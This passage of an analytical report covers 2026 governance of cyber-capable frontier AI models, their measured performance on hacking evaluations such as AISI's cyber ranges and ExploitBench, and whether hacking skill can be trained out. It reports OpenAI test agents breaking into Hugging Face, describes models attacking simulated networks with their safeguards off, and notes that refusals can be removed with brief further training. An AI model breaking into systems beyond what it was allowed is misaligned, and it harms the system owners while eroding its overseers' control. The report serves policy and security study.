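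At a meeting on December 3, the companies set a deadline of December 31 for forming the internal teams and hiring the outside auditors, and one of January 31, 2027 for having minimum standards for their controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The board committees also aim to meet by January 31.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei described it as only "a start". Outside auditors could still help, because they may see failures that a company would prefer not to publicize. But each company hires its own auditors, who will check whether the company's controls work, and the company still decides who may use a model.

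Some members of Congress want the government to have a clearer power. In July, after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports. Lieu had also signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's use of export law. The two positions are compatible because a statute could both grant a shutdown power and limit it.

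### The European power to restrict a model

The European Union's arrangement is more orderly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, mainly through its AI Office. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include help with large-scale cyberattacks, and must report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself. If this raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

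This comes much closer than the June directive to what Anthropic said it wanted. The grounds are in a public statute that applies to every developer, and a company can challenge a decision in court. But the procedure may be too slow for an emergency. The AI Office can open a structured dialogue with the developer before it requires any measure. This is fairer than a 90-minute deadline, but it gives attackers more time if the danger is real.

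The power also applies only within the EU. If the Commission banned a model, European defenders would lose it while attackers could keep using it from elsewhere. The Commission can't use this power to obtain a model for European hospitals and utilities either. It had to negotiate its own access to Mythos with Anthropic, and confirmed an agreement on June 1, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

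### Those who want development to stop

Some critics think controlling release comes too late. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's report *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*.

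*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a public movement called Team Human that wants governments to achieve something similar through an international agreement to slow AI down.

The break-in at Hugging Face gives these critics some support, since no rule about who may buy a model would have stopped it. The companies also cannot easily dismiss the risk as fanciful when they warn investors and lawmakers about it.

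The lawsuit is still unlikely to succeed. California lets private parties sue under its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property, and most of the harm the plaintiffs fear has not happened yet. A judge would also have to decide which models count as too advanced, a question Congress has not settled. An injunction would bind five American companies but not Moonshot or other foreign developers, and it would not remove the flaws that existing models can find. If it also stopped the companies from building better models for defenders, foreign competitors could catch up while much of the old software remained unpatched. A treaty that included China would avoid much of this problem, but governments would have to negotiate it and find a way to verify compliance.

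## Do the models outperform human experts?

Every position on who should have these models depends partly on how good the models are. Withholding a model takes little away from an attacker who could hire any competent specialist to do the same work at the same price, but it takes away much more if the model can do work that no specialist can.

A fair test would give a model and several of the world's best specialists the same time, budget and unfamiliar targets. Both sides would use their normal tools, and the targets would have working defenses and staff who watch for intruders. Judges would check every reported flaw without knowing who found it, and would penalize false alarms. The model would have to win repeatedly, because one victory could come from luck or from a target that suited it. The published tests meet only some of these conditions, so no single score can show whether models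 outperform human experts.

### Contests with people

In August 2016, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, an early contest between seven fully automatic systems. Each had to find flaws in programs it had never seen, repair its own copies and attack those of its rivals. The winner, Mayhem, then finished last against human teams at DEF CON, a hacker conference whose organizers had adapted their annual contest to the machines' format.

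Mayhem relied mainly on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, a mathematical method for finding which inputs lead a program to a given point. It had no language model. The DEF CON match was fair in one important respect, because both sides attacked the same new programs over the same period. But the programs ran on a simplified operating system, so Mayhem avoided much of the complexity of real software.

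In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professional testers and several AI agents search for vulnerabilities in a research university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 for up to ten hours of work. They built a harness called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other models and a separate component checks each finding before submission. One version of ARTEMIS used only GPT-5, while the other mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but the comparison with the professionals used only the first ten.

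Each valid vulnerability earned points for its technical complexity (C) and its severity (W):

total score = Σ (C + W)

The severity score, W, ranged from 1 for a minor observation to 8 for a critical flaw. The difficulty score, C, combined the difficulty of detecting the flaw, D, with the difficulty of exploiting it, E. Participants who exploited the flaw received D + E, and those who only confirmed it received D − 0.2E. The scoring therefore rewarded difficult work more than a typical commercial test would.

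| Participant | Findings | Valid | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Second-best human | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex agent, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

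The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. That would put it near the "Expert" level in Morris and colleagues' grid, two levels below superhuman, although ten people are too few to locate the 90th percentile of a profession. The professional who beat it had studied the public part of the network before the official start, which may account for some of the lead.

ARTEMIS could pursue several leads at once, with up to eight subordinate agents working in parallel, while one of the best human testers noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also broke into an older server that the humans abandoned because their browsers would not load its page. But ARTEMIS could not operate graphical interfaces well, and it missed a critical flaw behind one, which eight of the ten human testers found. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints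 about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so it had the technical skill to confirm them but had not identified where to look.

The conditions helped the agents in some ways. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The test was also shorter than a typical commercial one, which lasts one or two weeks and gives people more time to build on what they find. The GPT-5 version cost about $18 an hour to run and the mixed version $59, compared with $60 for a professional. These models are now more than a year old, so the results are a lower bound on what a good harness can do today.

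For a newer, indirect comparison, the firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts to establish how long various hacking tasks take, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from early 2026, had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take an expert roughly three hours. Failing half of such tasks does not seem superhuman, even if the successful attempts were quick.

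### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest series of results on whole attacks. It began with capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. "Expert" describes the difficulty of the tasks, so the score does not mean that the model outperformed 73% of experts. Each task tests one skill in isolation, while a real intruder has to combine dozens of steps across many machines.

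AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had never completed it. Together, the two results make a real improvement more likely. GPT-5.5 completed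 The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

These ranges were easier to attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody tried to stop it, and it lost nothing by setting off alarms. An attacker with a 60% success rate can try again after failing on an undefended network, but on a defended one the first failure may alert the staff and end the attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

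### The hardened range

AISI built harder ranges to find out. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. The network is divided into corporate, management and research areas, and its protections include encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI did not plant a way in, and it told the model only to gain administrative control of the research area.

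AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, about three times the five hours in the headline. This record is compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but it is far better than the results on the easier range in April.

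*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which describes the models succeeding by forming hypotheses, designing experiments and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. It is closer to original security research than to following a known procedure.

The median run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-6 Astra, it cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester, a specialist would have to finish the same work in under three hours to match the $168 price.

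However, several conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a well-run company network:

- **No one responded.** Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team or defensive AI investigated alerts or removed the intruder.
- **The models had extra starting access.** A configuration error in a router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.
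- **Some protections were missing.** AISI turned off a set of Windows features that protect passwords and other secrets, because they worked poorly in the simulation. The software also lacked patches released since September 2026.
- **The models' own safeguards were off.** The results show what the models can do, and do not show what a public user could get them to do.

The network was also small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which AISI considers unusual for a modern organization. This makes it less realistic but not necessarily easier to attack, since real networks have users who make mistakes and old systems that accumulate flaws.

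The most serious limitation of Zero Energy is that it had no responders, so it did not require attackers to avoid detection. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by an AI security firm, reports that Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on short tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra may therefore have improved least at avoiding detection.

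Irregular also tested Astra on real systems. The model solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" category. It did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, which suggests that human difficulty ratings don't reliably predict how hard a task will be for a model. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts had more success against a well-protected browser and operating system. The two evaluations differed in their targets and in how much skilled help the model received, and either difference could explain the gap.

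### How fast the ability grows

AISI also tracks progress with a measure called a time horizon. It first establishes how long each task in a set takes a human expert, then estimates the length of task that a model completes with a chosen probability, here 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits these estimates to an exponential curve:

horizon after t months = starting horizon × 2^(t/d)

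In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The horizon would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a one-time break.

Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus estimated that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, although it used a 50% success threshold. AISI derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from the work of METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons for software engineering. AISI's own estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, so the trend before Mythos does not depend on a single result.

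The estimates for the newest models are much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks are now too easy to measure the limit of its ability. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. The results therefore understate what the newest models can do with more tokens.

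A time horizon cannot show that a model is superhuman, because it is measured on tasks that people have finished or could finish. A model that reliably completes 12-hour tasks can match the experts who set the times, possibly at greater speed. The measure would not detect whether the model could also solve problems that no expert can.

### Building exploits

The strongest evidence that models have become exceptional comes from building exploits. Carlini and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models on flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

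Memorization is a common problem with such tests. Language models learn from public text that includes many explanations of old flaws and the attacks that used them. A model may appear to solve a problem when it is recalling the answer. The Firefox flaws came from Anthropic's own search of the browser, so no public exploit was available for the model to learn. Zero-days are an even clearer test, because nobody could have published an answer to a flaw that was still unknown. The model still benefits from what it has read about exploitation in general, as a human expert does.

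Outside researchers have since built larger tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on three of them.

**ExploitBench** uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Chrome and many other applications. The model receives the vulnerable version and the patch, with the engine's defenses switched on. A program checks which of 16 increasingly serious capabilities the model achieves, the highest being the ability to run any code inside the engine. Mythos Preview achieved this highest capability on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same harness, and the only other model on the leaderboard to succeed did so on 2 flaws with a proprietary harness.

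ExploitGym is a benchmark of 898 patched flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other widely used software. Each model had two hours per flaw, and the researchers switched off some standard defenses. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Its 17% success rate understates its skill, because many of the flaws cannot give an attacker full control. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that an estimated 60–70% can, and counting only those would raise the rate to about 27%.

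SCONE-bench covers smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Anthropic ran a version with 12 contracts that real attackers had exploited after January 1, 2026, later than the training data of every model tested. Given eight attempts at each contract in simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million in simulated funds. The next best model took about $20 million. The result shows that one model can match what many different attackers achieved, at least on contracts selected for having a known weakness.

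Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, so the results call for some caution. For ExploitBench, though, it gave the complete records to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results.

One of those creators, Seunghyun Lee, also made one of the few direct comparisons with human judgment. In one case, Mythos Preview used an approach that Lee and the writer of an earlier exploit for the same flaw had discussed and quickly dismissed as too complex. The model's exploit worked almost every time, while the known human ones worked only some of the time. Lee knew of no public description of the technique. This is one flaw out of 41, but it is good evidence that the model can sometimes do better than the specialists who worked on the same problem.

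The original ExploitBench has become too easy for later models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a newer test from 20 recent flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's scores as 39.0% on this test and 42.4% on ExploitGym. Memorization may explain part of the drop from 100% to 39%, but the newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI also reports that, while attempting the newer test, Astra found two zero-days, which it could not have memorized.

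### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combined its roughly fifteen benchmarks into an index of cyber ability. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be placed on one scale. Epoch then fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores since early 2025 and measured how far each new model was above it.

Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, at a level expected in about November 2026. Epoch's 90% interval is 3 to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead, but the size of its lead is uncertain. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

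The index also helps explain why some people saw little difference between the two models. Early comparisons often used an older version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. The gap appeared once researchers tested the April version on harder benchmarks.

Most of the benchmarks measure exploit-building and only one explicitly measures defense, so the index is a poor guide to other security work. It also compares models only with earlier models, so a model seven months ahead of the trend could still be worse than a good human specialist, or already be better than every human specialist.

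### Finding flaws

The evidence on vulnerability discovery is weaker. Epoch had no benchmark hard enough for the best models, so it looked at how many serious vulnerabilities 21 major organizations had published. The count was 142% above its 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Project Glasswing began.

The new model may not account for all of the sharp rise in flaws found, because Anthropic's credits and OpenAI's support for similar searches probably increased spending at the same time. An organization that searches ten times as much code will find more flaws even with last year's model. To measure the effect of the model alone, researchers would need to give an old and a new model the same budget and the same code.

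XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, came closer to such a comparison. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6 in XBOW's tests, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. This supports the claim that the model itself was better. But the advantage was smaller after XBOW accounted for cost, because giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results for less money. AISLE's results with small models, despite their limitations, also suggest that Mythos is not the only way to find such flaws.

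Reports from Glasswing partners are favorable but informal. Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that several leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. These judgments deserve some weight because they come from experienced professionals assessing their own software. But the partners did not compare the models with a control group of human experts with the same budget.

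### The curl results

Daniel Stenberg, cURL's maintainer, gave a less favorable report. He opened *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026) by stressing that the Mythos scan had found only one vulnerability. He called Anthropic's launch a very successful marketing stunt. Epoch AI quotes his conclusion that he saw no evidence that the new setup was noticeably more advanced at finding issues than earlier tools.

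cURL is an unusually difficult target. It has about 185,000 lines of code, which experts had audited many times, and its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. One new flaw is therefore compatible with two explanations: Mythos was only slightly better than those scanners, or few flaws were left for any tool to find. Later discoveries count against the second explanation. By November, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities during 2026, and further scans were still finding more, although some of these may have been in new code.

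One of those scans came from Anthropic itself. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the results of the company's free service for open-source projects, which sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5. The maintainers examined all of them:

| Maintainers' verdict | Number |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug with no security impact | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
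| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last case, the suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the report warned about. Still, 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, identified a real defect, which is impressive for such heavily examined code. The scanner was worse at identifying which defects mattered. Only 11% of the reports described vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standards, which they had recently made stricter, and even the one that Anthropic rated medium severity turned out to be low.

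This complicates Epoch's suggestion that Mythos Preview's main advantages in discovery are fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. Stenberg does not know which model the scanner uses, so the two findings may concern different systems. But XBOW found a similar weakness in Mythos Preview, rating it excellent or good at detecting flaws but only fair at assessing threats and mediocre at judging whether commands were safe. An expert who knows how people use the software still has a clear advantage in these tasks.

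### A jump or a trend

Meserole told a congressional subcommittee in June that the latest models were not an unexpected jump (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). He directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He wanted lawmakers to see that the abilities had been predictable, so that they would prepare for the next ones.

Part of his evidence comes from a software engineering benchmark. In early 2025, researchers forecast that the best score would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later reached 93%. He also describes steady progress in finding flaws. An AI system found and patched a flaw in the database SQLite during a DARPA challenge in 2024, university researchers found 15 zero-days with AI in the spring of 2025, and Google's Big Sleep agent had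 found about 20 by that summer.

This evidence is persuasive about coding and discovery, but it does not cover exploit-building, where Epoch and Anthropic found the largest change. A score already close to 100% also cannot rise much. Meserole and Epoch may therefore both be right about the skills they examined, with models getting better at finding flaws for two years and then much better at exploiting them within a few months.

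Whether to call this a jump matters less for policy than it may seem, because when an ability doubles every few months, a model can stay on trend and still cross an important threshold from one release to the next. In April, the best model sometimes took over a weakly defended network, and by December two models could reliably take over a hardened one.

### Where "superhuman" fits

The term "superhuman" is most clearly justified for the models' speed and scale. No human team could read millions of lines of code as quickly and cheaply as current models. A chess engine is superior in a different way, because it chooses better moves than even a grandmaster with unlimited time. A model that finds the same flaws as an expert at a fraction of the price has a great practical advantage without deeper insight.

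The strongest case that models also surpass human experts in skill is in building exploits for browsers and similar software. In the case Lee describes, a model did so for a single flaw, and newer models are stronger than Mythos Preview. But Cheng and colleagues compare models only with other models, so their scores do not show how leading exploit developers would have done on the same flaws in the same time. In finding flaws, the models are more safely described as "comparable to an elite researcher." The evidence does not support calling them superhuman at avoiding detection or judging severity.

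None of these tests compared a current frontier model with the best specialists on the same defended targets, given equal time and money. Lin and colleagues came close, but they used 2025 models, ten recruits and a network whose staff let the attacks continue. A new version should also include specialists who work with the model, since skilled attackers and defenders would probably work that way. According to Zorz, AISI expects that human guidance could improve on the Zero Energy results, but AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

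## Can hacking skill be separated from general ability?

If a developer could remove hacking skill from a general model without weakening its other abilities, it could release that model to everyone and reserve a specialized version for vetted defenders. If hacking skill grows with general ability, every stronger general model will also be a stronger hacking tool, and its developer will have to decide again who gets access.

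A model that refuses to build an exploit may still be able to build one. Evidence that hacking skill can be separated from general ability therefore has to come from models that lack or lose that skill but remain good at other work.

### How the skill arises

Anthropic's experience suggests that hacking skill and general ability go together. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the improvements that made it better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. This is plausible because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw properly and an attacker who wants to exploit it both have to know which inputs trigger it and what the program then does wrong.

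An attacker has to get past the software's defenses as well as find a flaw, so a model may learn to repair flaws before it learns to exploit them. In March 2026 Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". The company regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash they cause on five levels. Opus 4.6 peaked at the third level, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control over what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. A developer could release a model like Opus 4.6 mainly for repair with fairly little risk, but Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only about a month after describing Opus 4.6 this way.

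Anthropic's statement about training describes what the company intended, but not how much security material the model learned from. Moonshot investigated this question for its own open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the model's hacking ability rose steadily as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Even if, as Maier concludes, nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, practice on security tasks teaches hacking. The skill can therefore emerge unplanned and still depend partly on material that a developer could remove.

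Removing a model's hacking skill may weaken its other abilities. In *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, Google credits "rigorous training in the highly demanding domain of cybersecurity" with some of the coding and reasoning gains in its general model. If Google is right, cutting security training would also make a model somewhat worse at ordinary programming. Google lists this training among several innovations and does not say how much it contributed.

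### A strong general model that hacked poorly

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, seemed to show that hacking skill can be separated from general ability when Moonshot released it in July. It scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in cybersecurity, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). British and American government testers measured the gap in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On ExploitBench's 41 browser-engine flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the leading models did so on an average of 20. In the simulated network The Last Ones, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

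Distillation is one possible explanation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the result to an accusation by Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable's outputs. Fable blocks exploit work for the public, so its outputs would have contained little of it, and K3 would have missed hacking skill by accident. But K3 was also behind in mathematics, which Fable does not block, so distillation is at best part of the explanation.

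Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) offers a better one. Irregular concluded that K3 was short less of security knowledge than of the reliability needed to keep a long operation on course and recover from setbacks. K3.1 Pro's results support this. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports scores for both models from the testing firm Artificial Analysis:

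| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (multi-step coding) | 13% | 67% |
| CyberGym, the firm's version (software flaws) | 58% | 95% |
| Cyber Index (security) | 41% | 64% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 59% | 61% |
| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% |

Hacking scores rose along with scores on long, multi-step coding tasks, while knowledge and science scores barely changed. This suggests K3 was weak at agentic work in general more than at hacking in particular. It also makes separation look difficult, because customers most want an agent that persists on long tasks, and a developer could hardly remove that persistence to prevent hacking. Comparing two versions of one model cannot prove the link, but the hacking scores rose even though Moonshot had tried to hold them down.

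### Moonshot's filter

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training data and practice tasks but kept general coding. The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts.

It used an in-house test of exploit-building. According to Maier, the test covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual defenses switched on. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run code of its choice. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores in the second column below, and the third column shows how many tasks each score would represent in a test of 21.

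| Model | Score | Tasks out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered (released) | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 19 |

The share of the improvement over K3 that survived the filter is:

(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

This figure slightly understates the filter's effect, because scores close to 100% have little room to rise. The odds of success avoid that problem. The unfiltered model solved about 9.5 tasks for every one it failed, the filtered model about 4.3, and K3 about 0.5. The filter therefore cut the odds by more than half. Most of the improvement over K3 still survived by either measure, including about 73% when measured by the logarithm of the odds.

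The test's small size is a more serious problem. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, which suggests that the test has 21 tasks or a small multiple of that number. If it has 21, the filter's measured effect is two tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference that small or hide a much larger effect. The rise from 7 tasks for K3 to 17 for the filtered model is much harder to attribute to chance.

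The comparison with K3 also mixes the filter's effect with other changes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with "substantially larger post-training compute" across hundreds of kinds of task. The 83% measures how much the model improved despite the filter, but not which part of the extra training caused the improvement. Because K3.1 Pro began as K3, the filter could not remove anything K3 had already learned about security. A model that had never seen the filtered material might do much worse.

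Separation also requires the filtered model to remain good at everything else. Released scores show that K3.1 Pro is a strong programmer, but not whether filtering made it worse at ordinary coding. That would take a comparison with the unfiltered version, and Maier's detailed account mentions none. Outsiders can now test the released weights, but they would need the unfiltered version too to make the comparison.

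Moonshot's filter may have met the company's modest goal, which Baptista reports is to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On Moonshot's own test, the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model, and the filtered one did not. But the filter did not produce a general model without hacking skill. Given a hint, the filtered model still builds working exploits for 81% of recent flaws, which makes it a powerful hacking tool.

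### Models tuned for security

Developers have had more success adding hacking skill than removing it. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model then scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark based on known software flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still trailed both on ExploitBench's exploit-building tasks. Targeted training can therefore raise one security skill above a model's general level without improving the others as much.

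Google measured the effect of tuning more directly in July, when it searched the browser engine V8 with a general model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and a version tuned for security. ThaiCERT's *Google launches Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (2026) reports that the tuned model found 55 confirmed vulnerabilities, the general one 47, and Opus 4.6, another general model, 36. Tuning raised the total by 17%, less than the 31% difference between the two general models. On this target at least, the general model already had most of the tuned model's ability. The tuned model did find 10 flaws that both of the others missed, so it was also of some use alongside them.

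Google prioritized fixing flaws over exploiting them in its successor, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which makes the model a test of whether repair can be separated from attack. The Chrome security team got 2.6 times as many correct patches from it as from the best commercial models, which are much larger. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of patching, it scored 47.2%, compared with 47.8% for a leading model, at a much lower cost.

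The model is also strong at discovery, scoring 86.2% on CyberGym, above Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SC Media's *Google launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber*. This shows that a smaller model can match larger ones at a specific security task. However, several models now score in the mid-80s, and a lead of a point or two means little.

None of these scores shows that the model is bad at attack. Wiz, a security company, reported that the model found 7.5–9.7% more than other leading models on a penetration testing benchmark, which suggests that some offensive skill came with the defensive training. Google may have shifted the balance toward repair, but it restricts the model to trusted defenders because the model has looser safeguards than the general version. To show that it had separated repair skill from attack skill, Google would have to compare how well the tuned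 and general models build exploits with safeguards off.

### Whether OpenAI's Cyber models know more

The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber differed from the general GPT-5.5 mainly in that it refused fewer requests. When OpenAI introduced it, the company said it had "primarily trained" the model to be more permissive and did not expect it to outperform GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The access levels listed in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also differ mainly in permissiveness for most vetted defenders, who got GPT-5.5 itself with more precise safeguards.

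Later versions added some skill. In June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive and more capable, and it scored 85.6% on CyberGym against 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The specialized model failed about a fifth fewer tasks. To make GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol further in finding zero-days and combining exploits, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In OpenAI's test with requests for advanced work, Sol completed almost none, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed nearly all.

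These figures suggest that most of what an approved customer gains comes from the model's greater willingness to complete requests. The two kinds of test measure different things, so nobody can divide the benefit exactly, but a gain of a few points on a skills test is small compared with a rise from almost no completed requests to nearly all of them. The balance may be shifting toward skill. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits a researcher sets, and Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*, reports stronger exploit abilities.

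The case also shows that a model's refusals can be easy to remove. With a short course of further training, OpenAI turned a model that avoided security work into one that helped with it. The training had to add little hacking knowledge because the general model already had it.

### Three places to draw the line

A developer can try to hold back hacking skill in the training data, in the trained model or when people use it.

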